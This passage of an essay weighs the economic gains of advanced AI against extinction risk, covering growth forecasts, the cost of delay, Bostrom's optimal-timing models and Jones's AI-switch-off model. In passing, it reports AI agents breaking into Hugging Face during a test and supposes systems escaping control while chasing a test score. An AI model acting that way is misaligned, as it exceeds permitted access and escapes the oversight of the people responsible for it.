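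### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour. It separated views on the technology from views on the economy by asking participants first for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants then forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

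On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median forecast for growth was 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049. That is above most official forecasts, but close to the 2.4 percent of recent years. Assuming rapid progress raised the median to 3.3 percent in the earlier period. The table gives the later forecasts, together with the share of adults who work or look for work and the share of wealth that the richest tenth of households own:

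| Median forecast | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI specialists, rapid progress | Superforecasters, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

At the start of 2025, 62.6 percent of adults were in the labour force, and in 2023 the richest tenth owned 71.2 percent of wealth. In the rapid-progress scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute somewhat more than half of the fall in participation to AI, or about 10 million people, and most of the rest to an ageing population.

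One percentage point of extra growth is surprisingly little from a technology that would be better than people at most work. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the economists most often pointed to slow adoption, but they also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from sure, though. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual ranges for rapid progress, they found a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent by mid-century.

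In the survey, most of the economists' disagreement about long-run growth remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, so better evidence on that pace would settle only part of the argument. This counts against the explanation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the spread of growth forecasts to AI researchers expecting human-level AI while most economists do not.

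The sample is small and self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom about 3 percent completed the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences changed the growth forecasts only a little. The forecasts also don't describe an economy without limits on AI, because the instructions reminded participants that regulation might delay the use of capable systems.

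### What a year of delay costs

Suppose that growth would rise from a lower rate *g*₀ to a higher rate *g*₁ and stay there, and that a law postpones the change by *D* years. Output at every later date is then lower by a share of

1 − e^(−(*g*₁ − *g*₀) × *D*).

The growth rates here are continuously compounded, as in the Anthropic scenarios. For a delay of one year the formula gives:

| Growth without and with the new AI | Output lost at every later date |
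|---|---|
| 2.5% and 3.5% (economists, rapid progress) | 1.0% |
| 2.4% and 5.4% (modest and substantial scenarios) | 3.0% |
| 2.4% and 15.4% (modest and extreme scenarios) | 12.2% |

The American economy is about $36 trillion in the substantial scenario, so 3 percent of it is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. A ten-year delay would lower output at later dates by 26 percent in that scenario and by 73 percent in the extreme one.

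The loss looks smaller when measured in waiting time. If the economy grows at 2.4 percent during a one-year delay and at 5.4 percent afterward, it reaches any given level of income about seven months later than it would have without the delay. If it grows at 15.4 percent afterward, it is about ten months late. With very fast growth, a delay costs a large percentage of output, but the economy still reaches the same income within months of when it otherwise would have.

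All this assumes that the higher growth lasts. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three older inventions. The light bulb permanently raised output per hour, but its effect on growth faded once everybody had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. If AI is like the light bulb, a delay reduces output far less. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 8.3 percent and growth then returns to normal. A one-year delay lowers output only while AI is spreading, and the losses add up to about 8.3 percent of a single year's output. In the second row of the table, the economy loses 3 percent of output every year, or about 90 percent of a year's output over three decades.

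Korinek and colleagues project that AI will add little to the stock of ideas by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, it adds only 0.6 percent, because research also needs physical work such as running experiments. They call this a lower bound because they leave out some of the ways AI research could speed itself up.

The calculation also assumes that the law delays all the gains by exactly as long as it lasts. The loss could be larger if researchers left the field or investors lost confidence. Dolat Capital, a brokerage cited by the Tribune, warned that slower development of the most advanced models could lengthen the wait for returns on AI investment. The loss could be smaller if firms spent the time learning to use the systems they have. The most important assumption for this dispute is that everyone survives with or without the law. Korinek and colleagues state that they leave catastrophic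 risks out of their model, so their scenarios show the gains from AI if it goes well.

### What AI has added so far

The IMF estimates that AI-related technology investment added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025 (Gulf News, *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*, 2026). A moratorium on new data centres would immediately put much of this at risk. But data centres pay off only if people find good uses for them. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest American technology firms for the first time spent more on investment than they earned from operations. According to an opinion article in the IMF's magazine (2026), GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count this spending, but understate its wider effects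 because they miss productivity gains elsewhere.

Trials of single tasks give higher figures. Korinek and colleagues use figures from field trials and leading firms that show gains of 35 to 57 percent, and an earlier estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude implied that people did tasks about five times as fast. Much of such a gain can disappear before it reaches a customer. MIT Sloan's account of a software study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

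This is what the bottleneck formula would lead one to expect. If both figures described the same developers, the result would fit a world in which writing code is about 36 percent of the work behind a release and AI speeds up nothing else, since

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.30.

People still have to decide what to build, check the code and test it. Developers may also have put more into each release, which a count of releases would not show. The missing downloads are harder to explain, although users have limited time for new software, however good it is.

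The finding supports the cautious forecasts for now. It doesn't show that the bottlenecks will last, because AI may also get better at testing and reviewing, and firms may reorganise once code takes little work to produce.

### Lives

The best measurements of lives that AI could save come from driverless cars. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash reports came from a federal database that outsiders can check.

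Even these results do not yet measure deaths. Human drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause less than one death over 57 million miles, and a low count for Waymo would prove nothing. Serious crashes of any kind were also few, so the 85 percent figure is uncertain.

If driverless cars replaced all others and deaths fell by the same 85 percent, the United States would avoid around 34,000 of its roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. The cars would take decades to spread, but a law that delayed the whole process by one year would still lead to about 34,000 more deaths in total, just as delaying the light bulb by a year loses one year of its full benefit. A law against superintelligence need not delay driverless cars, since a car that drives well can't do much else.

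Evidence on new drugs is thinner. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of molecules that companies had discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs in the past. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, a rate similar to that of other drugs, but the sample was only ten molecules. One of the most promising is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a fatal lung disease. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo.

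Human trials are the bottleneck in drug development because they take years, however quickly a computer finds the molecule. Delaying AI would therefore postpone new drugs by no more than the length of the delay, and by less if testing capacity is already short. Much more would be at stake if superintelligence could defeat ageing, but no trial yet provides evidence on whether it could.

### Whether growth measures the benefit

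The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle doubts that GDP growth follows from what a technology can do. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and that problems stop driving growth once they are solved. In the mid-nineteenth century, a person had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP. Like Albrecht, Coyle expects people to spend more on human work once AI makes mental work equally cheap, and AI's share of the economy to shrink as a result.

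This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer economic growth from AI's abilities, as Musk did when he suggested applied intelligence as a proxy for growth. It is a weaker reason to think that people would lose little by waiting, because GDP may understate their loss. Electric light, for example, is worth far more to people than its share of GDP. GDP also leaves out most of what people do with AI at home.

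O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school, which opposes pursuing GDP growth in rich countries because economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and growth in these countries has been falling anyway. They expect explosive growth to be catastrophic for the environment even if AI makes factories more efficient, because firms would use the savings to produce more. On this view, slower growth is hardly a drawback of slowing automation and could be a benefit.

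Their last reason does not count against growth, and AI might reverse the trend. The claim about wellbeing is disputed. Other researchers find that wellbeing keeps rising with income, though each extra dollar adds less as people get richer. But the survey gives the claim some support. The median economist expected a typical household to earn $100,000 in 2050 with rapid progress and about $92,000 with slow progress, but expected average life satisfaction to be slightly lower with rapid progress, at 6.5 instead of 6.7 out of 10. The argument is weakest for poor countries, where many people's needs are still unmet.

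### Who would receive the gains

In the Anthropic scenarios, most of the gains go to owners of capital. By 2030, capital income is 19 percent above its path without AI in the substantial scenario and 81 percent above it in the extreme one, while total labour income is only 1.4 and 0.5 percent higher, respectively. In the extreme scenario, people in office and professional jobs together earn 31 percent less, while builders, carers and others whose work AI does not affect gain about as much as the office and professional workers lose. If investors are slow to supply capital, the average wage in that scenario falls 9 percent below its path without AI.

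If these figures are right, a year's delay would cost workers as a group very little by 2030, unless governments would otherwise have taxed the gains and shared them out. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate the office workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, households that spend all they earn lose the equivalent of two fifths to two thirds of their consumption, and he estimates that temporarily keeping their spending on trend would cost up to a fifth of GDP. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its economic policy framework that the main challenge is sharing the gains widely rather than stimulating growth.

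Opponents of a slowdown can fairly answer that there is nothing to share if the growth never comes. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) describes fast growth as a source of tax revenue for the workers it hurts. How much ordinary people lose from a delay therefore depends partly on politics, since the same lost output matters much more to them in a country that would have taxed it.

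### Gains that do not need stronger AI

Michigan Public quotes Korinek as saying that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however amazing it is. The reverse also holds, because wider use of existing systems would bring gains without any new ones. His model allows a rough estimate, since it treats what AI can do and how much people use it as separate numbers. Multiplying the two by the gain per task and by labour's 60 percent share of income comes close to the productivity gains in the paper. (As in the paper, a gain of 42 percent enters as its logarithm, 0.35.) For mid-2026 the result is

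0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percent. If AI's abilities stayed as they were but people used it for 40 percent of the work it can affect, as in the substantial scenario, the gain would rise to 1.2 percent, over a third of that scenario's 3.2. If they used it for all such work, the gain would be 2.9 percent. That is nearly the whole gain of the substantial scenario, but only a fifth of the 14 percent that the same sum gives for the extreme one.

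These figures probably understate what existing AI could do. The 14 percent reflects tasks for which people were already using Claude noticeably in late 2025, and it gives half weight to work that AI only assists. But no technology reaches every possible use, and firms might adopt AI more slowly if they knew that better versions were not coming.

Some useful systems are not at the frontier. Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, wants to spread what he calls small AI, which does not depend on large language models, among farmers, clinics and schools in poorer countries, according to Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). A limit on training the largest models would not affect such projects.

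How much of the gain a slowdown would forfeit therefore depends heavily on whether it restricts development or use. If the gains resemble those in the modest or substantial scenario, a government could pause development of the most advanced systems for a year or two and keep much of the benefit, because firms would still be learning to use what they have. In the model, nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. If the extreme scenario is within reach, most of the gain would come from systems that do not exist yet, which are also the ones that people who fear extinction most want to delay.

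## Ethical arguments for and against putting survival first

How much of the gains from automation a government should give up to reduce the risk of extinction depends on how bad extinction would be. The people alive at the time would lose the rest of their lives. Many philosophers think the greater loss would be the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born later, perhaps over millions of years. Others deny that this is a loss, arguing that people who never exist cannot miss out on anything.

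### Killing 99 percent and killing everyone

The British philosopher Derek Parfit closed his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes, each worse than the last. An online reference entry, *Derek Parfit*, lists them as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the death of 99 percent, but he believed the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent was much greater.

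If one counts only the dead, most people are right. With 8.2 billion people alive, killing 99 percent means about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 82 million. But Parfit was thinking of what could come afterwards, as The Psychologist, a British magazine, explains. Even a few survivors could keep civilisation going for millions of years, which extinction would make impossible. If 100 million people were born each year for the next million years, they would number 100 trillion, about 12,000 times today's population.

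The magazine describes a study in *Scientific Reports* in which most people did not share Parfit's view, as he had predicted. This doesn't show that he was wrong, but it suggests that voters may not accept a lower income for the sake of people who might live in the year 100,000.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) responds to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who ranks extinction among the very worst outcomes. She holds that a world in which she has no third child is exactly as good as an otherwise equal world in which she has one. On this view, an extinction disaster harms the people whose lives it cuts short, but the absence of later generations does not make the world worse.

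Both positions have a consequence that most people don't believe. If adding happy people is neutral, humanity would lose nothing by dying out painlessly because everyone had decided not to have children. If adding happy people is good, couples have a moral reason to have a third child whenever the child would be happy.

### Ten million years of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003), a philosopher then at Oxford, applies the value of future people to space settlement and estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying it. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, it could hold 10²³ people. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling it means the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers could run simulated human minds, Bostrom estimates the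 loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

This looks like an argument for the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom draws the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Suppose that a flourishing future would last *T* years. A delay of *D* years loses a share *D*/*T* of it. If the delay also raises the chance of reaching that future by *Δ*, and the chance was already high, the gain and the loss are equal when

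*D* = *Δ* × *T*.

If humanity's future would last a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, and Bostrom writes that it would be worth an even longer one. By the same formula, a one-year slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. Even the largest estimates of lost growth hardly matter compared with the value of reducing the risk, and Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should simply minimise existential risk.

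The result assumes that a happy life counts equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom says that some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion. But at an ordinary, constant discount rate of 1 percent a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by about 1 percent, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years.

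In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström recalls Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström is very worried about AI himself, but he wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally. A leader who did could sacrifice millions of people for a change in risk far too small to measure.

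The argument from irreversibility does not depend on humanity settling other galaxies. If people wait, they can still build superintelligence later, but if it kills them, they cannot undo that. This is a good reason to delay whenever the extra time might teach them something, but a poor reason for a permanent ban, which is also irreversible. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth can achieve. If humanity needed superintelligence to reach other stars, giving it up permanently would count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

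### AI as humanity's successor

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers intelligent life from Earth, whether or not it is human, and nearly all the future lives in his larger estimate are simulated. One could therefore argue for haste. If AI systems can have experiences worth having, and if they spread through the galaxies after people died out, most of the value in his calculation would remain.

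At the AI summit BGI24, David Wood, a writer on future technology, encountered the related argument that it might be unethical to keep sentient AIs from coming into existence, since we can already imagine them. He calls this a sleight of hand. Roberts's view suggests why, since imagining a third child does not give that child a claim to be born. But people who defend a slowdown for the sake of unborn humans can't use this reply, because unborn humans don't exist yet either. They have to argue that human lives matter more than AI lives, or that the AIs would probably not have good lives.

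The second argument is strong. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and a system that escaped control while pursuing a test score would be an unpromising successor. Let *s* be the chance that AI successors would have a future as valuable as ours. Extinction then loses only 1 − *s* of the value. If *s* is 50 percent, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million. A one-year delay that achieved this reduction would stop being worthwhile only if *s* exceeded 99.99999 percent.

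Someone who expects AIs to have much *better* lives than people could still favour haste. Even then, it would make sense to spend some time making sure that the AIs' lives would be better. And the people the AIs replaced would find little comfort in having a worthy successor.

### Absolute priority and heavy weight

The slogan that survival outweighs any economic benefit can give survival absolute priority or only a heavy weight. Under a heavy weight, extinction is an enormous but finite loss. If that loss is *V*, a benefit *B* justifies an added risk *p* whenever

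*B* > *p* × *V*.

Absolute priority makes *V* infinite, so that no benefit is ever large enough.

A rule that always puts survival first would close a laboratory whose vaccines save millions of lives, because nobody can prove that a virus will never escape from it and kill everyone. The rule would treat a perfume laboratory that posed the same risk in the same way.

Giving survival absolute priority also fails to justify a slowdown by itself, because humanity could die out without AI too. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other new technologies threaten humanity anyway, and that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help against them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction this century were 3 percent without superintelligence and 2.9 percent with it. Absolute priority would then require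 governments to build it, even if it made everyone poorer.

Giving survival a heavy weight is enough to explain why people refuse reckless gambles. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a lifting bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. A passenger with 40 years left would lose nearly five months of life on average to save five minutes. The trade would break even at a risk of about 1 in 4 million. Yet the same family accepts the normal risk of the ride, which is roughly 1 in 20 million over five miles at American death rates.

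In the taxi example, waiting means losing five minutes. Bostrom uses a different comparison for superintelligence because he thinks waiting for it would lead to many deaths.

### The case from people now alive

Most critics of slowdowns say little about population ethics, but many implicitly take a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that matter are those on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice these are mainly people now alive, because a law that slowed AI would change when couples meet and conceive. The people born a century later would be different individuals from those who would have been born without the law, so none of them could complain that it had made them worse off.

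Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He wrote that if people now alive had no chance of enjoying a cosmic future, sudden extinction would be a very important concern but not a completely dominating one, because each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average. If some of them could live long enough to enjoy that future, they would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. His 2026 paper works out how to balance these risks.

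In that paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps several months to live, and his risk of a fatal heart attack grows daily. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

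The disease in this comparison stands for ordinary death. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 16 months. The two figures balance only if superintelligence would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a large assumption.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, *L*₁ the number if it succeeds, and *x* the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ is greater than *L*₀, or

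*x* < 1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁.

He sets *L*₀ at 40, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *L*₁ he supposes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk of extinction, people would live another 140 years on average instead of 40.

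The 1,400 years are speculative, since no trial has shown that anything can stop human ageing. But under the model, launching would be worthwhile even with much smaller gains. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, still well above most forecasts of the danger. A 10 percent risk would be worth taking for an extra four and a half years. The economist Charles Jones likewise finds that people should accept more risk if AI lengthens their lives.

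People may not value the thousandth year of life as much as the fiftieth, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics on which each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. In the simple choice, this lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 percent.

All these limits count against a permanent ban, but they do not show that a temporary slowdown is wrong, because they leave out the option of launching later at lower risk.

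### How long to wait

Bostrom adds the option of waiting by assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, one year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. In his model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved four fifths of them, which is also 2 percent of people. Waiting longer is therefore hardly worthwhile.

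More exactly, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one and *r* the yearly rate at which the risk shrinks. With Bostrom's death rates and a reduction of a tenth each year, this is about 19 percent. He extends the formula to cover a discount rate and a better quality of life, which gives these waiting times:

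| Risk if launched now | Counting years of life only | With a 3% discount rate | With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the best waiting time, because most of the extra years of life lie centuries ahead and so count for little. A better life after success shortens it, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate, waiting remains best at any risk above 34 percent, however good life would become. If life after success is sufficiently better, discounting shortens the wait instead, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

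In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 50 percent, and counting only years of life, the best wait is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. It drops to 3.9 years if research halves the risk each year, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best, because waiting achieves so little.

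These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying. That chance has to be 2.5 percent to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 62 million people die each year, about three quarters of one percent of the population, because most people are still young. At that death rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent instead of 19. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best wait is then about eleven years instead of eight months, or somewhat less because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

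An average also hides a conflict between age groups. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting another year. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year would want to launch as soon as the risk from launching fell to about 32 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would make the best launch date earlier.

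That conclusion would reverse if life beyond about 70 added little, since the old would gain less and the young would risk missing a full life. Bostrom doubts that people tire of life itself. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

Other medical progress would make waiting less deadly. Bostrom calculates that if treatments were about to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, people could wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten. Commenters on the paper complained that he treats this possibility as a side case, although it could save the same lives without the gamble.

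### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom's practical advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system ready to launch, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during the early part of that pause, because researchers can examine the real system and use its abilities in their work. In his more detailed model, research advances very rapidly for weeks or months, then quickly for about a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts a few months to a few years. If developers can also test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results instead of fixing a date.

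In several of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up development to reach this productive stage sooner. This assumes that developers can study a finished superintelligence without losing control of it. In his model, the danger comes only with the launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a system can escape while researchers are still examining it, hurrying to reach that stage is much riskier than the model implies.

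Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start for extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He thinks a government moratorium could last too long, especially if it grew out of a broad political movement against AI, and could push development into the military. A global prohibition might become permanent, and enforcing it might threaten freedom. He notes, however, that a voluntary pause by the leader could last only a few months at present, while the best pause in his model is often longer.

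Bostrom concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This does not reassure Häggström, who calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless advice that follows from his calculations. Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers and worries that it will further motivate Anthropic's Dario Amodei to press ahead at full speed.

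### What living people want

Häggström finds it most striking that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, whereas Häggström also cares about future generations. He finds it almost as striking that Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. He suspects, though he has no survey to prove it, that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, launching AI for their benefit would be extremely paternalistic.

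One commenter illustrated this objection by changing the simple model. In the new version, a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, rather than carrying a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 people have now, so launching is better under the model. Almost anyone would call this launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the original gamble, because some people are certain to survive and can have children. Parfit's comparison supports the same judgement.

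Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

His reply about the 97 percent is fair, but the objection also applies to his better models, in which the best moment to launch can come when the risk is 19 percent. The corresponding lottery would kill nearly one person in five. The distinction between killing and letting die is less convincing here, since deciding to launch a system that may kill everyone is itself an act.

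Bostrom takes into account that people care about each other. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the grandchildren might want an earlier one to save their grandparents, so he expects the two wishes to roughly cancel out. But this covers only people who are already alive. Many people also want their families, their countries and humanity to continue after their own deaths, and extinction would make that impossible.

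People disagree about how strongly the living wish to protect later generations. Governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries, but they also let emissions and public debt grow, which burdens later generations. Bostrom has argued that politics comes closer to serving living citizens than to serving all possible future people. He regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible mixture of views.

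Even a modest concern for the future changes his results considerably. If the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, people who count only their own years of life should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 20 years and launch at about 6 percent.

The models also assume that everyone either dies or lives well. Some commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the superintelligence. Others pointed out that long life might go only to a few. Either possibility lowers the risk that people should accept. Bostrom mentions a possibility that raises it, which is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

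### Risk without consent

Häggström thinks developers need informed consent before they launch a superintelligence, because people could not refuse the launch the way a heart patient can refuse surgery, however good the odds. It would endanger those who object as much as those who agree. Häggström faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and this objection would hold even if every number in Bostrom's models were correct.

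Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because somebody would always refuse. Häggström considers that too strict and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Governments already permit cars and power stations that will kill a few people who never agreed to them, because most citizens accept the risk and benefit from the result.

A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because it would still let most people risk the lives of the rest, and children and later generations would have no vote. No one has ever held a worldwide vote, and a national law is a poor substitute, since American voters cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria.

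Defenders of rapid progress can reply that a slowdown also lacks consent. A law would make a dying patient wait without her agreement, even if she would gladly take the gamble. But she cannot take the gamble alone, because it puts everyone else at risk too. Most people also think killing somebody is worse than failing to save somebody, which gives the person who refuses the gamble a stronger claim than the person who wants it.

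This asymmetry has limits because the size of the risk matters here too. Few people would let a tiny risk to everyone block a treatment that was certain to save millions. Consent also depends on what people know. Someone who has heard only of the cures, or only of the danger, has not meaningfully given or refused it, and even experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of hundreds.

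## How much extinction risk economic models accept for growth

Economists who model this trade-off imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone, regardless of consent, to maximize total well-being. Bostrom's models mainly weigh one cause of death against another. The economic models also include income, so they can show how much growth would justify a given chance of extinction.

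The best known come from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

### When to switch AI off

In Jones's model, people can run an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate *g* but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Running it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*) and gives humanity an e^(−*δT*) chance of surviving. To simplify, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. A planner chooses *T*, everyone faces the risk, and any survivors keep the higher consumption permanently, with no further growth.

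One more year of AI raises consumption by a share *g*, but it also brings a chance *δ* that everyone dies. To compare the two, the planner needs the value of a year of life, meaning what people would pay for one more year, measured in years of average consumption. Jones takes $250,000 as a typical American figure. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If *v* stands for this value, the extra risk costs *δ* × *v* and the extra growth brings in *g*. The planner should therefore run the AI until

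*v* = *g* / *δ*.

With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, *g*/*δ* is 10. The multiple of their consumption that people will pay for another year of life, *v*, starts at 6, so switching the AI on is worthwhile. That multiple rises as people get richer, and the planner stops running the AI when it reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on the risk aversion coefficient *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and

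*v* = 6 + ln *c*,

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, so people have to become 55 times as rich. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If *γ* is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and

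*v* = 7*c* − 1.

This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, so the planner stops once people are 57 percent richer. The AI runs for 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If *γ* is 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance.

At a risk of 2 percent a year, *g*/*δ* is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so for all three values of *γ* the planner never switches the AI on. The cutoff is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones calls his two risk rates "completely made up", and the surveys and industry estimates imply yearly risks from a few hundredths of a percent to 33 percent. With *γ* at 1, an increase of less than one percentage point in the yearly risk, which nobody has measured, moves the planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never switching the AI on.

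The model also assumes that the danger ends when people switch the AI off. Those who fear losing control of AI doubt that people could switch it off.

### Why even infinite wealth justifies little risk

When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. Economists call this bounded utility. For *γ* = 2, Jones's formula for a year's wellbeing is

*u* = 7 − 1/*c*.

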